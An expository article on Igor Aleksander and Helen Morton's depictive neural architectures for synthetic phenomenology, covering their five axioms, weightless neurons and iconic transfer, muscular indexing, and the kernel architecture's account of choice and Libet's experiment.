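# Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton's depictive neural architectures and synthetic phenomenology

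## Who Aleksander and Morton are, and the five axioms they started from

Igor Aleksander of Imperial College London and Helen Morton of Brunel University proposed depictive neural architectures as a route to synthetic phenomenology. A depictive neural architecture is a design for an artificial neural network whose inner states represent the world as outside the machine, at locations determined by the machine's own movements. Phenomenology is the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Aleksander and Morton use "synthetic phenomenology" to mean building machines whose inner states have a phenomenal character, while other researchers use it to mean describing whatever experience a machine might have, or using a machine to specify the contents of human experience.

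In *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, Aleksander and Morton (2009) use "phenomenal" in an engineering sense, for a state that governs a system's behaviour by reflecting the properties of the real world. Philosophers usually call a state phenomenal when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee. An engineer can check whether a machine's states reflect the world, but that leaves open whether the machine feels anything.

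### The two authors

Aleksander worked on pattern recognition before he turned to consciousness. At Brunel University, where he became professor in 1974, he worked with Bruce Wilkie and John Stonham on WISARD, a machine that recognised images with "weightless" neurons. Most artificial neurons learn by adjusting the strength, or weight, of their connections, but a weightless neuron stores its responses to binary input patterns in a lookup table. A company began selling WISARD in 1984, the year Aleksander moved to Imperial College London. He is now an emeritus professor of neural systems engineering there, according to the college's profile page *Igor Aleksander*.

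Aleksander and Morton wrote the textbook *An Introduction to Neural Computing* (1990), which contains an early definition of weightless systems, and *Neurons and Symbols* (1993). Their two 2007 pieces, "Phenomenology and digital neural architectures" and "Depictive architectures for synthetic phenomenology", apply this kind of engineering to experience. In 2012 they published *Aristotle's Laptop*, a book about what they call the informational mind. In it they identify a mind with the state structure of specialised parts of a living or artificial brain, as Gamez (2014) explains in *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*. A state structure consists of all the states a machine can enter and the transitions between them. They also adopt the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's requirement that the connections in those parts integrate enough information to make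 each state unique and indivisible.

### How the idea developed

Most of the theory developed in work that Aleksander published without Morton. He gives the dates in *Models Consciousness* (2004), a set of tutorial slides. His public work on the possibility of a conscious machine began with a memorial lecture in 1992. His book *Impossible Minds* followed in 1996, with one postulate and eleven corollaries. In January 2000, Aleksander and Barry Dunmall, who designed the group's simulation software, published the theory of depiction in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*. Aleksander introduced the axioms at Skövde in Sweden in 2001, and he and Dunmall published them in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2003. He set them out again in 2005 in *The World in My Mind, My Mind in the World*, a book he wrote alone.

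So depiction and the axioms both predate Aleksander's papers with Morton, and Dunmall contributed to each. But in *From Turing to Conscious Machines*, Aleksander (2022) gives Morton an earlier part, tracing the idea to their book *Neurons and Symbols*. He writes that they recognised in that book that a robot could be artificially conscious if its "brain" were a neural state machine whose states learned to "depict" events. A neural state machine is a network whose outputs feed back as inputs, so its next state depends on both its present state and its external input. Aleksander was writing nearly thirty years after the book, using vocabulary that he dates to 2000 in his own slides. Most likely, the neural state machine as a model of mind goes back to that book, and Aleksander worked out the theory of depiction later, with Dunmall.

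The axioms appeared in 2001, the same year as a workshop that gave the field some standing. The Swartz Foundation, which normally funds meetings on brain science, brought 21 neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists to Cold Spring Harbor in New York to discuss whether machines could be conscious. In *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines*, Aleksander (2007) reports that they agreed on little about definitions, but did agree that no known law of nature forbids subjective feelings in artefacts. This is a modest finding, since nobody there had a law that would predict such feelings either, but Aleksander credits it with starting several lines of research.

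### The question behind the axioms

Aleksander distrusts the noun "consciousness" and prefers to speak of "being conscious", by which he means the inner experience of an out-there world, a self, a past, a future, intention and fiction. He asks, as an engineer, what set of mechanisms could support those inner sensations. The slides give two reasons for asking. The practical one is to build machines, such as a robot that explores Mars on its own, that approach the competence living things have because they are conscious. The other is to find out what being conscious involves, with the clarity needed to design a working system.

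The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked, "What is it like to be a bat?" Aleksander agrees that only the bat can answer that. He asks instead what the bat's brain must do for the bat to know what it is like to be a bat, a question he thinks science can answer. This question is easier partly because it presupposes that the bat has experience and concerns only the mechanism behind it, whereas it is in doubt whether a machine has experience at all.

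Aleksander starts from introspection to get from sensations to mechanisms. He remarks that introspection is good enough for developing designs, though psychologists have shunned it as evidence. Each axiom is a feature of being conscious that a person finds by looking inward. The designer asks what a physical system would need to support each feature, and the answers should fit together into an architecture.

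### The five axioms

Aleksander (2009), in *Designing Conscious Systems*, states the axioms in the first person, and the slides of 2004 add detail about the mechanisms.

| Axiom | What introspection reports | Mechanism it is said to need |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | I am at the centre of a world that is "out there" | Neurons that combine sensory signals with signals about eye, head and body movement |
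| Imagination | I can remember past experience and imagine things I have never experienced | Feedback connections that keep patterns of activity going without sensory input |
| Attention | I am conscious only of what I attend to | Signals that direct the senses to important events, with an internal version that works during imagination |
| Volition | I can select what I want and act to obtain it | Learned chains of states, which a need such as hunger steers |
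| Emotion | I can evaluate the results of different plans from past experience | A part of the network that rates imagined outcomes by earlier rewards and discouragements |

Aleksander illustrates the last two axioms with a diner choosing from a menu. The diner explores the dishes in imagination and likes some of them, but is afraid of putting on weight. The network sometimes settles such a conflict arbitrarily, and Aleksander suggests that this can give the organism a certain feeling of freedom.

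Aleksander treats the self as a corollary rather than giving it an axiom of its own. In his account, combinations of sensory, imagined, attentional and emotional states lead to descriptions that begin with "I". This is a little awkward, because every axiom in its first-person form already begins with "I" or "my".

The wording of the axioms has changed over the years. Aleksander called the fourth axiom "planning" in the 2004 slides and in 2007. In 2009 he and Morton called it "volition", shifting the emphasis from imagining future events towards wanting something and acting to get it. He returned to "planning" in 2022. The fifth axiom changed more in substance. In 2004 the axiom was that emotions and decisions affect each other. By 2009 emotion had become mainly a means of evaluating plans.

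A larger difference is between two versions of the whole set of axioms. The version Aleksander gives in 2022, citing the paper with Dunmall, concerns an agent A and a world S that A can sense. Its first axiom is that A can be in internal states that depict parts of S, which leaves out both the "I" and the feeling. An outside investigator who knows how A works could establish whether A has such states, but only the subject can report "I feel that I am centred in an out-there world". The method depends on treating the first statement as the engineering counterpart of the second, which is an interpretation. The feeling to be explained is known through introspection, but the claim that a particular mechanism would explain it comes from the designer.

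### What the axioms can and cannot establish

Aleksander's axioms serve as a designer's list of requirements, which he can revise without abandoning the whole theory. They differ from axioms in mathematics, which are premises used to prove theorems. Aleksander and Dunmall used mathematical notation in 2003 for clarity and did not claim to have a rigorous deductive system. They described the approach as open-ended and expected others to add to it. The axioms also differ from those of integrated information theory, Tononi's account of consciousness. Its proponents take their axioms to be self-evidently essential to every instance of consciousness and derive quantitative postulates from them, according to the *Symposium on Bayne, "On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness"*.

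In the 2004 slides, he concludes that the five axioms seem to be necessary, but that a sufficient set "may be very large and investigator dependent". If that is right, a machine that lacks any of the five mechanisms is not conscious on this theory, but a machine that has all five might not be conscious either. Even the claim that the axioms are necessary rests on a few people's introspection. Clowes and Seth, in *Axioms, properties and criteria*, would rather use artificial models to develop theories of consciousness than start from axioms to build a conscious artefact.

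Some of the five axioms were better developed than others. By 2004 the group had models of imagined colour and shape, of face recognition through eye movements, and of planning in an object-stacking task. It also had a mobile robot, which Aleksander said met the first three axioms and half of the fourth. None of the models he listed covered emotion. Five years later he still described volition and emotion as topics of current research.

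### The contrast with functional models

Aleksander places work on machine consciousness on a spectrum from functional to material. Researchers at the functional end ask what it is to behave in a conscious way, while those at the material end ask which mechanisms are essential for being conscious.

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars published in 1988, is the functional model that Aleksander discusses most. In it, many unconscious processes, such as memory and perception, compete to place their output in a shared workspace. The system then broadcasts the winning output to all the other processes, which changes their states. Baars identifies the conscious event with this broadcast. Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis used the theory to design a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors, a job that human staff had done before. Franklin claims that users may attribute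 consciousness to the program because it performs a task for which a person would need conscious deliberation, but he does not claim that it has sensations.

Such a model does not restrict what a state is like inside. Aleksander and Morton connect this freedom with functionalism as the philosopher Ned Block describes it, in which a mental state is a state in a state machine. The state matters for what it leads to, and the machine can code it in any way. On this view, pain is whatever state disposes the organism to say "ouch" and to have further thoughts about the pain. An engineer could replace the code for pain with any unused code, and nothing important would change as long as the transitions stayed the same.

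Aleksander and Morton add the missing restriction that a phenomenal state must represent reality directly, as a decent approximation of what is outside. Aleksander takes "decent" to mean accurate enough for the organism to act without gross errors. The representation must be fine-grained enough to capture the smallest change in the world that the system is to become conscious of. This is why they use neural networks, in which many small elements can each carry a small part of the scene.

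Aleksander accepts that a conscious system and a non-conscious one might behave identically for as long as anyone assessed them, so investigators have to look at how the behaviour is produced. A functionalist may fairly ask what the restriction on coding adds if it makes no difference to behaviour. According to Gamez's account of their 2012 book, Aleksander and Morton answer that states which copy the layout and order of events correspond closely to experience as people find it, and that such states let an organism reason and plan more flexibly than abstract codes would. The second claim is about performance, so experiments with competing designs could test it.

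A machine can combine a global workspace with depiction, because the workspace determines how processes share information and depiction concerns the form that information takes. Murray Shanahan, also at Imperial College, built a version of the global workspace with weightless neurons in which the competing processes contained visual data directly. Aleksander and Morton regard this as a move towards phenomenology.

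### The two pieces of 2007

"Phenomenology and digital neural architectures", a six-page article in the journal *Neural Networks*, combines the study of first-person experience with networks of digital neurons.

"Depictive architectures for synthetic phenomenology" is a chapter in *Artificial Consciousness*, a collection edited by Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti. Aleksander, Awret and colleagues (2008) review the collection chapter by chapter in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*. Aleksander is one of the nine reviewers, but each assessment has a single author, and the one on this chapter refers to him in the third person and includes criticisms.

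According to that review, the chapter's main question is whether phenomenology applies to computation at all. Aleksander and Morton argue that a synthetic phenomenology requires a model to which a first-person point of view can be ascribed, and which explains how the machine represents "the way things seem" from its own perspective, in a form it can use for action. The reviewer also identifies three explanatory tasks in the chapter: how first-person states relate to the world they are about, how meaningful states arise without meaningful input, and how an agent comes to have a sensation of what to do next. The first three axioms and the theory of depiction bear mainly on the first two tasks. The third task belongs with the axioms on volition and emotion, which are less developed.

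Aleksander and Morton then apply their requirements to two designs: Shanahan's version of the global workspace and Aleksander's own "kernel" architecture, the minimal arrangement of modules that the axioms are said to imply. They conclude that one can discuss phenomenology at several levels of mechanistic description, and that doing so may suggest designs for useful new machines. They stop well short of claiming to have built a machine that feels. The reviewer judged the work "for the most part, extremely successful" and had reservations about the notion of depiction, but did not consider them "damning criticisms".

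## How weightless networks learn states that depict the world

In *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, Aleksander and Morton explain how to build a network whose states represent the world directly and in fine detail. They begin with a single weightless neuron. They then use a training method called iconic transfer to make the state of a whole network resemble its input, and signals about eye and body movement to locate the contents of that state in space.

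### The weightless neuron

A weightless neuron has n binary inputs and a lookup table with one entry for each possible input pattern. An entry can be 0, 1 or u, where u means that the neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random. Before training, every entry is u.

The neuron also has a teaching input, d, for "desired". In each training step it receives a pattern on its ordinary inputs and a 0 or 1 on the teaching input, and it stores the teaching value as its output for that pattern. If a later step gives the opposite value for the same pattern, the stored output goes back to u.

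A neuron that only did this would respond at random to every pattern it was not trained on. To generalise, the neuron responds to an unfamiliar pattern with the output for the nearest training pattern, which is the one that differs from it in the fewest positions (the smallest Hamming distance).

A neuron with three inputs can receive eight possible patterns. If it is trained to output 0 for 000 and 1 for 111, these two training steps also determine its output for the other six. It outputs 1 for 110, 101 and 011, because each differs from 111 in one position and from 000 in two. It outputs 0 for 001, 010 and 100, which are closer to 000.

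A four-input pattern can be equally close to two trained patterns. If training covered 0000 and 1111, the pattern 0011 differs from each in two positions. In their symposium paper *Axiomatic Consciousness Theory For Visual Phenomenology In Artificial Intelligence*, Aleksander and Morton (2007) settle such ties by choosing one of the nearest patterns at random.

The lookup table doubles in size with every extra input. A neuron with 288 inputs, the number in one of the simulations below, would need about 5 × 10^86 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A simulation therefore has to store only the training patterns and calculate the other responses as needed.

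### Iconic transfer

Iconic transfer takes each neuron's desired output from the input picture. In most other training, the designer decides what each neuron should output, for example 1 whenever a picture contains a face.

Suppose a network has k neurons, each taking its n inputs from randomly chosen points of a pattern P, such as a black-and-white picture. The designer connects each neuron's teaching input to a point of the same picture. A neuron whose teaching input comes from a black point then learns to output "black" for the pattern on its ordinary inputs at that moment. After training, the k outputs together form a pattern Q that is a sample of P.

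A set of wires could also copy a picture, but the trained network produces its copy from stored responses, so it can reproduce the original picture from a damaged version. Most of a neuron's inputs will still match the original training pattern, so that pattern is the nearest one and the neuron gives its original output.

The designer then feeds Q back into the network, so that each neuron takes some of its inputs from P and the rest from Q. This makes the network a neural state machine with Q as its state. The symposium paper expresses the difference from ordinary training in two lines, where i is an input and s is a state:

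- Ordinary training: (i, s) at time t → a new state, s′, at time t + 1
- Iconic transfer: (i, s) at time t → i at time t + 1

In the first line, the designer can choose any s′. In the second, the next state reproduces the input, so the two must have the same dimensions.

Aleksander and Morton call Q a phenomenal state because P alone determines it, and the environment reaches the machine through P. But P alone determines Q only during training, when the teaching inputs carry nothing but P. After training, the next state depends on both P and the present state, as the left-hand side of the formula shows. Their account of imagination relies on this dependence on the present state.

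A stored photograph also reproduces a scene in fine detail, but it would be odd to call it phenomenal. The symposium paper excludes photographs by requiring that the elements of the representation take part in a dynamic process, which the pixels of a stored image do not. In a neural state machine, each point of the picture is the output of a neuron and helps to produce the next state.

Iconic states are convenient to study because researchers can display them on a screen, with one point for each neuron, and check what the network has stored. Aleksander recommends comparing these displays with one's own introspection. Gamez points out that iconic learning works with any consistent mapping from data to neurons, even an arbitrary one, so the network need not contain a neat picture. If someone shuffled the neurons and kept all their connections, the network would work exactly as before, but the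 display would look like noise.

### Imagination as sustained and replayed states

Once a network has feedback, a learned state can outlast the input that produced it. Consider a neuron that takes 144 inputs from the picture and 144 from the state, in a network that has learned to stay in state A while it receives picture A. The picture then changes to something unfamiliar and unrelated. By chance, about half of the 144 picture inputs will differ from their training values, but all of the state inputs still match. The neuron's inputs are therefore about 72 positions away from the pattern it learned for A, and about 144 away from the pattern for some other, unrelated picture. It goes on giving the output for A. The other neurons do the same, and the state persists. (The figures assume pictures with equal numbers of black and white points. Line drawings, which are mostly white, resemble one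 another more, and this narrows the margin.)

The same mechanism can replay a sequence. If training presents pictures A, B and C in turn, each for a single step, the network is in state A when B arrives, so it stores B as the state that follows A. In the same way, it stores C as the state that follows B. Later, when the input is meaningless, state A leads to B and then to C. If A had stayed in view for two steps, the network would also have stored A as its own successor, and the feedback alone could not determine whether the network stayed in A or moved to B.

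Aleksander and Morton use these sustained and replayed states to explain imagination. According to Gamez, learned states in the models of their 2012 book become stable attractors, which are states that the network settles into from similar ones. After training, a network with its input disconnected can run through sequences that resemble dreaming or imagination. The models typically use a layer of 98 by 98 neurons and black-and-white images.

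Replay explains remembering better than it explains invention. The imagination axiom also covers things a person has never experienced, and for these Aleksander offers two brief suggestions. One is that fiction is a by-product of language. Presumably, this means that someone who has never seen an igloo can picture one when told it is made of ice bricks. The other is that the network makes random transitions between states, which could produce new sequences but doesn't explain why they would make sense.

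Molokopoy and D’Angiulli (2022), in *Multidisciplinary Intersections on Artificial-Human Vividness*, describe an experiment in which MAGNUS, an earlier network of Aleksander's, received parts of a portrait in sequence. It formed an internal state for each part, associated the states with words such as "eye", "nose" and "pipe", and learned how the parts fitted together, such as the pipe being in the mouth. They suggest that such a network could go on to represent a scene it had never met, such as a man and a woman kissing, and they see this as a hint of intentionality, the property of being about something. The experiment supports the claim about learned associations, while the new scene illustrates what the network might do.

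### The simulation of Betty the crow

Aleksander and Morton illustrate iconic transfer with a model of Betty, a crow in Oxford University's zoology department that made a tool to get food. The network has 144 by 144 neurons, one for each point of a black-and-white picture. Each neuron takes 144 inputs at random from the picture and 144 at random from the network's own state.

The researchers trained the network on a sequence of pictures showing a successful attempt to get a canister of food out of a jar. The first picture showed the canister in the jar and a rod that could be bent, and the rest showed how to make the tool that extracts the canister. After training, the first picture alone set off the whole sequence inside the network. Aleksander and Morton interpret this sequence as an imagined future action. Carrying out the action would empty the jar. A picture of the empty jar set off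 a different internal sequence, in which nothing happened.

So the network could recall a solution from a picture of the problem, and it responded differently when there was no problem to solve. It did not work out how to make the tool, because training had already supplied the answer. The simulation clearly demonstrates sequence memory, but it explains little about the ability that made Betty interesting. The two papers do not describe a mechanism that turns the internal pictures into movements of a beak, or measure how reliably the network recalled the sequence or how many sequences it could hold before they interfered with one another.

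The published figures for the simulation conflict. The caption to the pictures in *Designing Conscious Systems* gives the number of neurons as 2,076, but 144 times 144 is 20,736, so this is probably a misprint that omits the 3. The same caption gives each neuron 72 inputs from the picture and 72 from other neurons, whereas the main text of both papers gives 144 and 144. Both versions divide the inputs equally between picture and state, so the explanation of replay holds either way, but anyone rebuilding the network would have to guess which is correct.

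Aleksander and Morton call the network's behaviour only "quasi-phenomenal". The pictures show the jar and the rod as a bystander would see them, but phenomenology requires a first-person view. Iconic transfer copies whatever reaches the input, and nothing in this input indicates where the crow is or which way it is looking.

### Muscular indexing

To supply the first-person view, Aleksander and Morton use the axiom of presence, which they take to mean that the network must represent the world as unaffected by the organism's own movements. A copy of the retinal image would not do this, because the image shifts across the retina when the eye turns, even if nothing in the world has moved. In addition, only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, registers fine detail. A viewer therefore has to take in a face through several glances, each of which puts a different part of the face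 on the same foveal cells.

Their solution is to let signals about the muscles select which neurons represent the current image. Suppose the eye is looking at the nose of a face, at coordinates (0,0). The network represents the nose in an area of neurons with the same index. The gaze then shifts slightly to the ear, at (1,0), so that the ear occupies the fovea. With muscular indexing, the signal for the new eye position selects a new area of neurons, centred on (1,0), and the network forms its image of the ear there. Without movement signals, the image of the ear would replace that of the nose. According to the symposium paper, each area's image fades gradually, which leaves time to fill in the others as the eye moves. The resulting state covers more of the scene than the fovea can see at once, and the nose and the ear keep their places however the eye moves between them.

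In his 2004 slides, Aleksander calls the joining of "what" signals from the senses to "where" signals from the muscles "locking". He calls a design depictive if it captures this "out-thereness" and also builds complex events from minimal ones. By 2007 he and Morton had come to think it wrong to say that the world consists of minimal events. They attributed the fine grain instead to the perceiving mechanism, which in the brain means the neurons.

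The reviewer of their 2007 chapter in Aleksander and colleagues compares depiction to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's "being there", and objects that it must also involve "being here". An organism can feel that it is at the centre of a world only if it has a location from which the rest of the world is "there". On this reading, depiction amounts to a form of self-consciousness, which is more than the authors set out to explain. The objection has some force against the example of the face, because the coordinates locate each feature relative to the nose but do not indicate where the viewer is.

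### Eye movements and head movements

The symposium paper deals with the viewpoint more explicitly. It distinguishes four levels of visual experience by the movement that completes each one, using the example of a visitor entering the Houses of Parliament for the first time.

| Level | Movement needed to complete it | How the network represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Foveal view | None | The image at the fovea |
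| Eyefield | Eye movement | One state, which indexed foveal views fill in |
| Frontal view | Head and torso movement | Many eyefield states with links between them |
| Surrounding space | Walking or turning around | Sets of frontal views with links between them |

An eye movement therefore adds to the present state, while a head movement replaces it with another state of the same neurons. Aleksander and Morton had earlier assumed that head movements worked like eye movements, with a larger map to hold the results. They changed their minds because a map of everything the head had ever turned towards would use an implausible amount of neural tissue and have no clear point of view. In the new scheme, the centre of the eyefield corresponds to the direction the head is pointing, so every state has a reference point. A separate memory module stores the links between views, including the movement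 that leads from each view to the next.

The change affects what "depictive" can cover. Indexing by eye position gives an object a place relative to the head, so the object's place in the eyefield changes when the head turns. Only the pattern of links between states records its fixed place in the world. At any moment, the network depicts what is in front of it. The door behind the visitor is depicted in a state that the network could reach by turning around or by imagining the same transition.

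Aleksander and Morton tested the linking of views in a toy simulation. The "world" was a row of letters, each letter stood for a foveal view, and a window of three letters stood for the eyefield. In training, the window moved one letter at a time from the centre to one end and back, then did the same on the other side. When the researchers then started the network in a random state, it settled into one of the three-letter views and began to move through the others, producing the corresponding moves as well. The moves were random because the network had learned no particular order. When it produced an impossible move, such as going left from the leftmost position, the view stayed the same.

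This shows that a state machine can store movements together with views and use them to explore a remembered scene. But the simulation had no perceptual module, and the researchers put the three-letter views directly into the network's input. It therefore skipped the step from the face example in which eye position determines where each foveal image goes. Aleksander and Morton describe the rest of the paper as "purely a feasibility study".

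### Gaze-locked neurons and binding

The brain combines vision with signals about the muscles. Aleksander's slides list thirteen neuroscience papers as evidence of locking. In the first, Galletti and Battaglini (1989) found neurons in the visual area V3 of monkeys whose response to something in their field of view depends on where the animal is looking. Aleksander calls these neurons "gaze-locked".

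Neuroscientists usually call this effect a gain field. The neuron keeps responding to the same part of the retina, but the position of the eye makes the response stronger or weaker. According to *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields*, Andersen and Mountcastle first reported the effect, in area 7a of the monkey brain. Eye position significantly changed the responses of 61% of the neurons when the monkeys held their gaze at a set angle while a light flashed to one side, but only 10% when they could move their eyes freely. In the first task, responses tripled as the eye moved 20 degrees towards the neuron's preferred position.

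Gain fields support part of the theory by showing that "what" and "where" signals meet in single neurons, as locking requires. But muscular indexing needs something more selective, because the eye-position signal has to determine which group of neurons receives a given foveal image. Neurons that respond to a location relative to the head, wherever the eye is pointing, would be closer to this. The slides also cite a 1993 study by Galletti and colleagues of such "head-indexed" neurons in the parietal cortex. Simulations in *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation* suggest that neurons with gain fields are an important precursor of head-centred ones.

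Aleksander and Morton also use muscular signals to explain binding, the problem of how the brain unites features it processes in different places. Separate areas process colour, motion and shape, yet a person sees a single red ball rolling past. In their account, as Gamez summarises it, information about the body's position and movement links these areas. When the eye looks at the ball, the same eye-position signal selects the neurons for that location in all three areas. The three sets of neurons need no direct connection to one another, because the shared signal assigns red, rolling and round to the same region of space.

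Muscular signals could bind the features of objects that the viewer looks at one at a time. They work less well for two small objects that both fit within the fovea, such as a red bead beside a green one, because the eye position is the same for both. To match each colour to its bead, the network must also use the position of each bead within the foveal image. That information comes from the retina, so muscular signals can provide at most the coarser part of the binding.

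The crow simulation tests neither indexing nor binding. The network received each picture whole, so it had no gaze to shift and no movement signal to select one group of neurons over another. It also had only a single layer of black-and-white points, so there were no separate colour and motion areas to bind. The group's 1999 simulation of face recognition through eye movements, which Aleksander lists under the first three axioms, is closer to the example of the nose and the ear. A direct test of indexing would compare an eye movement and an object movement that produce the same change on the retina. A network with working muscular indexing should keep the object in the same place in the first case and move it in the second. Gamez adds that the movement signals must be genuine, since a designer can label any layer of neurons "motor data".

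## The kernel architecture and how it chooses an action

Aleksander's kernel architecture chooses an action through the interaction of four neural modules, for perception, memory, emotion and action. Aleksander and his Imperial College colleagues Mercedes Lahnstein and Rabinder Lee explain the mechanism in "Will and Emotions", a 2005 paper in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* of SSAISB, a British society for the study of artificial intelligence.

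That paper, which Morton did not co-author, offers a detailed answer to the question of how an agent comes to have a sensation of "what to do next". Aleksander and Morton took up this question in their 2007 chapter, according to the review by Aleksander and colleagues.

### The four modules and the signal between them

| Module | Its states | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (P) | p₁, p₂, p₃, … | Depicts what the senses receive, under the influence of bodily signals such as pain and hunger |
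| Memory (M) | m₁, m₂, m₃, … | Recalls experience and runs through possible actions |
| Emotion (E) | Intensities | Scores how much the organism wants each imagined result |
| Action (A) | a₁, a₂, a₃, … | Drives the muscles |

Each state of M has three parts, written mⱼ = (αⱼ, ρⱼ, εⱼ), where α is a remembered action, ρ is its result, and ε is the emotion that went with the result. For someone who imagines eating a pizza, the action is eating it, the result is the taste, and the emotion might be pleasure. One result can have several emotions attached, so the same person may also remember feeling guilty.

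A choice then takes place in four steps:

1. P depicts an option, such as an item on a menu, and this prompts M to recall the action, result and emotions that go with it.
2. E gives each of those emotions a number and adds the numbers up. The total is the option's "wantedness", w.
3. E adds a random number, r, to the total.
4. If w + r reaches a threshold, t, E sends a signal called z to both M and A. The signal holds M in its present state and prepares A to carry out the action in that state. If the sum falls short, M moves on to another option.

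The random number lets the organism choose even when two options are equally attractive or when none is attractive enough to reach the threshold on its own. Higher-scoring options are still more likely to trigger an action.

The kernel also has a link from action to perception, which carries the eye-position signals that muscular indexing requires. Aleksander and Morton describe this link in their 2007 symposium paper. They set volition and emotion aside there, so M's states pair views with movements and have no emotional part. The two versions are compatible, since a single memory could hold views, movements and emotions together, but neither paper includes a simulation of this.

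Some of the emotions that E scores are innate. The authors give the example of babies only a few hours old, who show fear when a large object moves towards them. Other emotions, such as jealousy or feeling hurt after a rebuke, develop with experience. The authors give no learning rule for E and list how these evaluations develop among their open questions.

### Which parts of the process the organism would feel

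Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee hold that an organism experiences only what it depicts. P depicts the world directly, and M does so indirectly, as a memory of P's states. E and A depict nothing. On this account, a diner would be aware of the dishes, their remembered tastes and the emotions that come with them, but not of the adding up or the random number.

The diner would notice the signal z only through its effect on M, which stops moving between options and stays on one. Aleksander and Morton identify this "freezing" with the moment a person becomes aware of having decided. In *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines*, Aleksander makes the compatible suggestion that a mental state consists of several sub-states, only some of which have a phenomenal character.

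The emotions are harder to fit into this scheme than the dishes. A depictive state represents something at a place in the world, and signals from the muscles indicate that place. The eyes can turn towards a pizza, but guilt about eating it has no such position. The authors say that fear, pain and pleasure are internally generated signals which reach the depictive areas and enter consciousness there as "visceral" sensations. This explains how an emotion could get into M, but not why it should count as depicted, unless depiction also covers states that have no location outside the organism. The idea might be extended to felt locations in the body, though guilt would remain a difficult case.

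### A worked example: choosing from a menu

The example used to illustrate the mechanism is a restaurant that serves only pizza, pasta and salad. A network of ten untrained neurons produces the random number. Each neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random, and the number is the count of 1s. The most likely count is 5, with a probability of 24.6%, while counts of 0 and 10 each have a probability of about 0.1%. The threshold is 7, a value chosen for illustration.

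| Dish | Pleasure | Lack of guilt | Wantedness | Count needed to reach 7 | Chance of deciding on one visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 or more | 82.8% |
| Pasta | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 or more | 62.3% |
| Salad | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 or more | 62.3% |

The percentages come from counting the output patterns of ten neurons. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns, 848 contain at least four 1s and 638 contain at least five.

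The authors then imagine 99 diners with identical feelings, 33 of whom are considering each dish at a given moment. About 27 of the pizza group decide to order (the authors say 28), along with 20 or 21 in each of the other groups. That leaves about 31 people still undecided.

The paper's calculation ends there. To extend it, suppose the undecided diners move down the menu, return to pizza after salad, and get a new random number at each visit. When everyone has ordered, about 43% have chosen pizza, 26% pasta and 31% salad. Salad beats pasta even though the diners want them equally, because more undecided diners reach it from the dish before. Pasta leaves 38% of the people who consider it undecided, and they move on to salad, while pizza sends only 17% of its visitors on to pasta.

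The starting point has an even larger effect. If all the diners start with pizza, 85% of them order it, 11% order pasta and 4% order salad. If they all start with salad, 64% order salad and only 32% order pizza, the dish they want most. This happens because E compares each dish only with the threshold, not with the other dishes. People often settle for the first acceptable option, so the behaviour isn't absurd, but it is misleading to describe it as choosing what one wants most.

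Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee interpret the threshold as a kind of mood. A hungry, relaxed diner has a low threshold and decides quickly, while an anxious, picky diner has a high one and deliberates for longer. Raising the threshold also brings the outcome closer to the diners' preferences. With a threshold of 10 and an even start, the average diner considers about ten dishes before ordering, compared with 1.4 when the threshold is 7. Pizza's share rises to 63%, while pasta gets 18% and salad 19%.

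The example shows that a simple circuit can resolve conflicting emotions and sometimes pick a less wanted option. The authors supplied the scores themselves, so the example does not explain how a network would arrive at a score of 3 for the pleasure of pizza.

### Why the diner feels free

Aleksander and Morton use the same example to explain the feeling of free will. Part of the feeling comes from general knowledge. People know from experience that restaurants offer a choice, just as they know there is a computer in the study, and they remember choosing differently under similar conditions. A prisoner who can predict that the usual slop will arrive at midday has no such knowledge. The rest comes from the process of choosing. M depicts the options in turn and then freezes on one, so the organism feels that it looked at what was available and took what appealed to it.

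The authors say that the feeling of freedom would be the same whether or not the choice was predetermined. They explain why an organism would feel free but leave open whether it is free in any stronger sense.

They also suggest that a diner who ended up with a less wanted dish might say, "I chose salad despite the fact that I don't like it all that much", and add that it is healthy. Health contributes one point to salad's score in the model, but salad ties with pasta and both score below pizza, so the random number and the order in which the diner considered the dishes decided the choice. The diner is unaware of the random number and would give the health benefit as the whole explanation, which is awkward for a model presented under a subtitle about shunning illusions.

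### Libet's experiment on the timing of willed movement

These illusions are the ones the psychologist Daniel Wegner attributed to conscious will. Wegner drew on an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Participants lifted a finger whenever they liked while electrodes recorded their brain activity. They also watched a dot move around a circle marked with numbers and noted where the dot was when they became aware of wanting to move.

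A change in brain activity, known as the readiness potential, began before the participants reported wanting to move. In the SSAISB paper, Aleksander, Lahnstein and Lee put the gap at about 350 milliseconds in the abstract and at half to three-quarters of a second in the main text. Libet is usually associated with the 350-millisecond figure. The longer interval is closer to the time between the start of the readiness potential and the movement.

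Wegner proposed in 2002 that an unconscious event in the brain causes both an action and the feeling of wanting to do it. The feeling comes before the action, so people mistake it for the cause.

The kernel provides another explanation. Libet's participants already knew what they were going to do and only had to decide when. Lifting a finger has no emotional consequences, so its wantedness is zero and the random number has to reach the threshold on its own. With ten neurons and a threshold of 7, the chance of this is 17.2% each time the random process runs. Reaching the threshold would take about six runs on average, and the wait would vary from one movement to the next.

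In the authors' account, M depicts the intention to lift the finger at some point. The random process in E eventually reaches the threshold and produces z, which they identify with the readiness potential. Perhaps half a second later M freezes, and the participant becomes aware of the decision and notes the position of the dot. The finger moves shortly afterwards. An unconscious signal before the awareness of deciding is therefore unsurprising on this account, and the authors regard the original, conscious intention as the cause of everything that follows.

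This is useful as an account of a possible mechanism. It shows that Libet's order of events is compatible with a conscious intention that starts the process, so the timing alone cannot prove that conscious will is an illusion. Someone who claims it is an illusion would also have to show that the earlier intention had no influence on the movement, and Libet's clock did not measure that.

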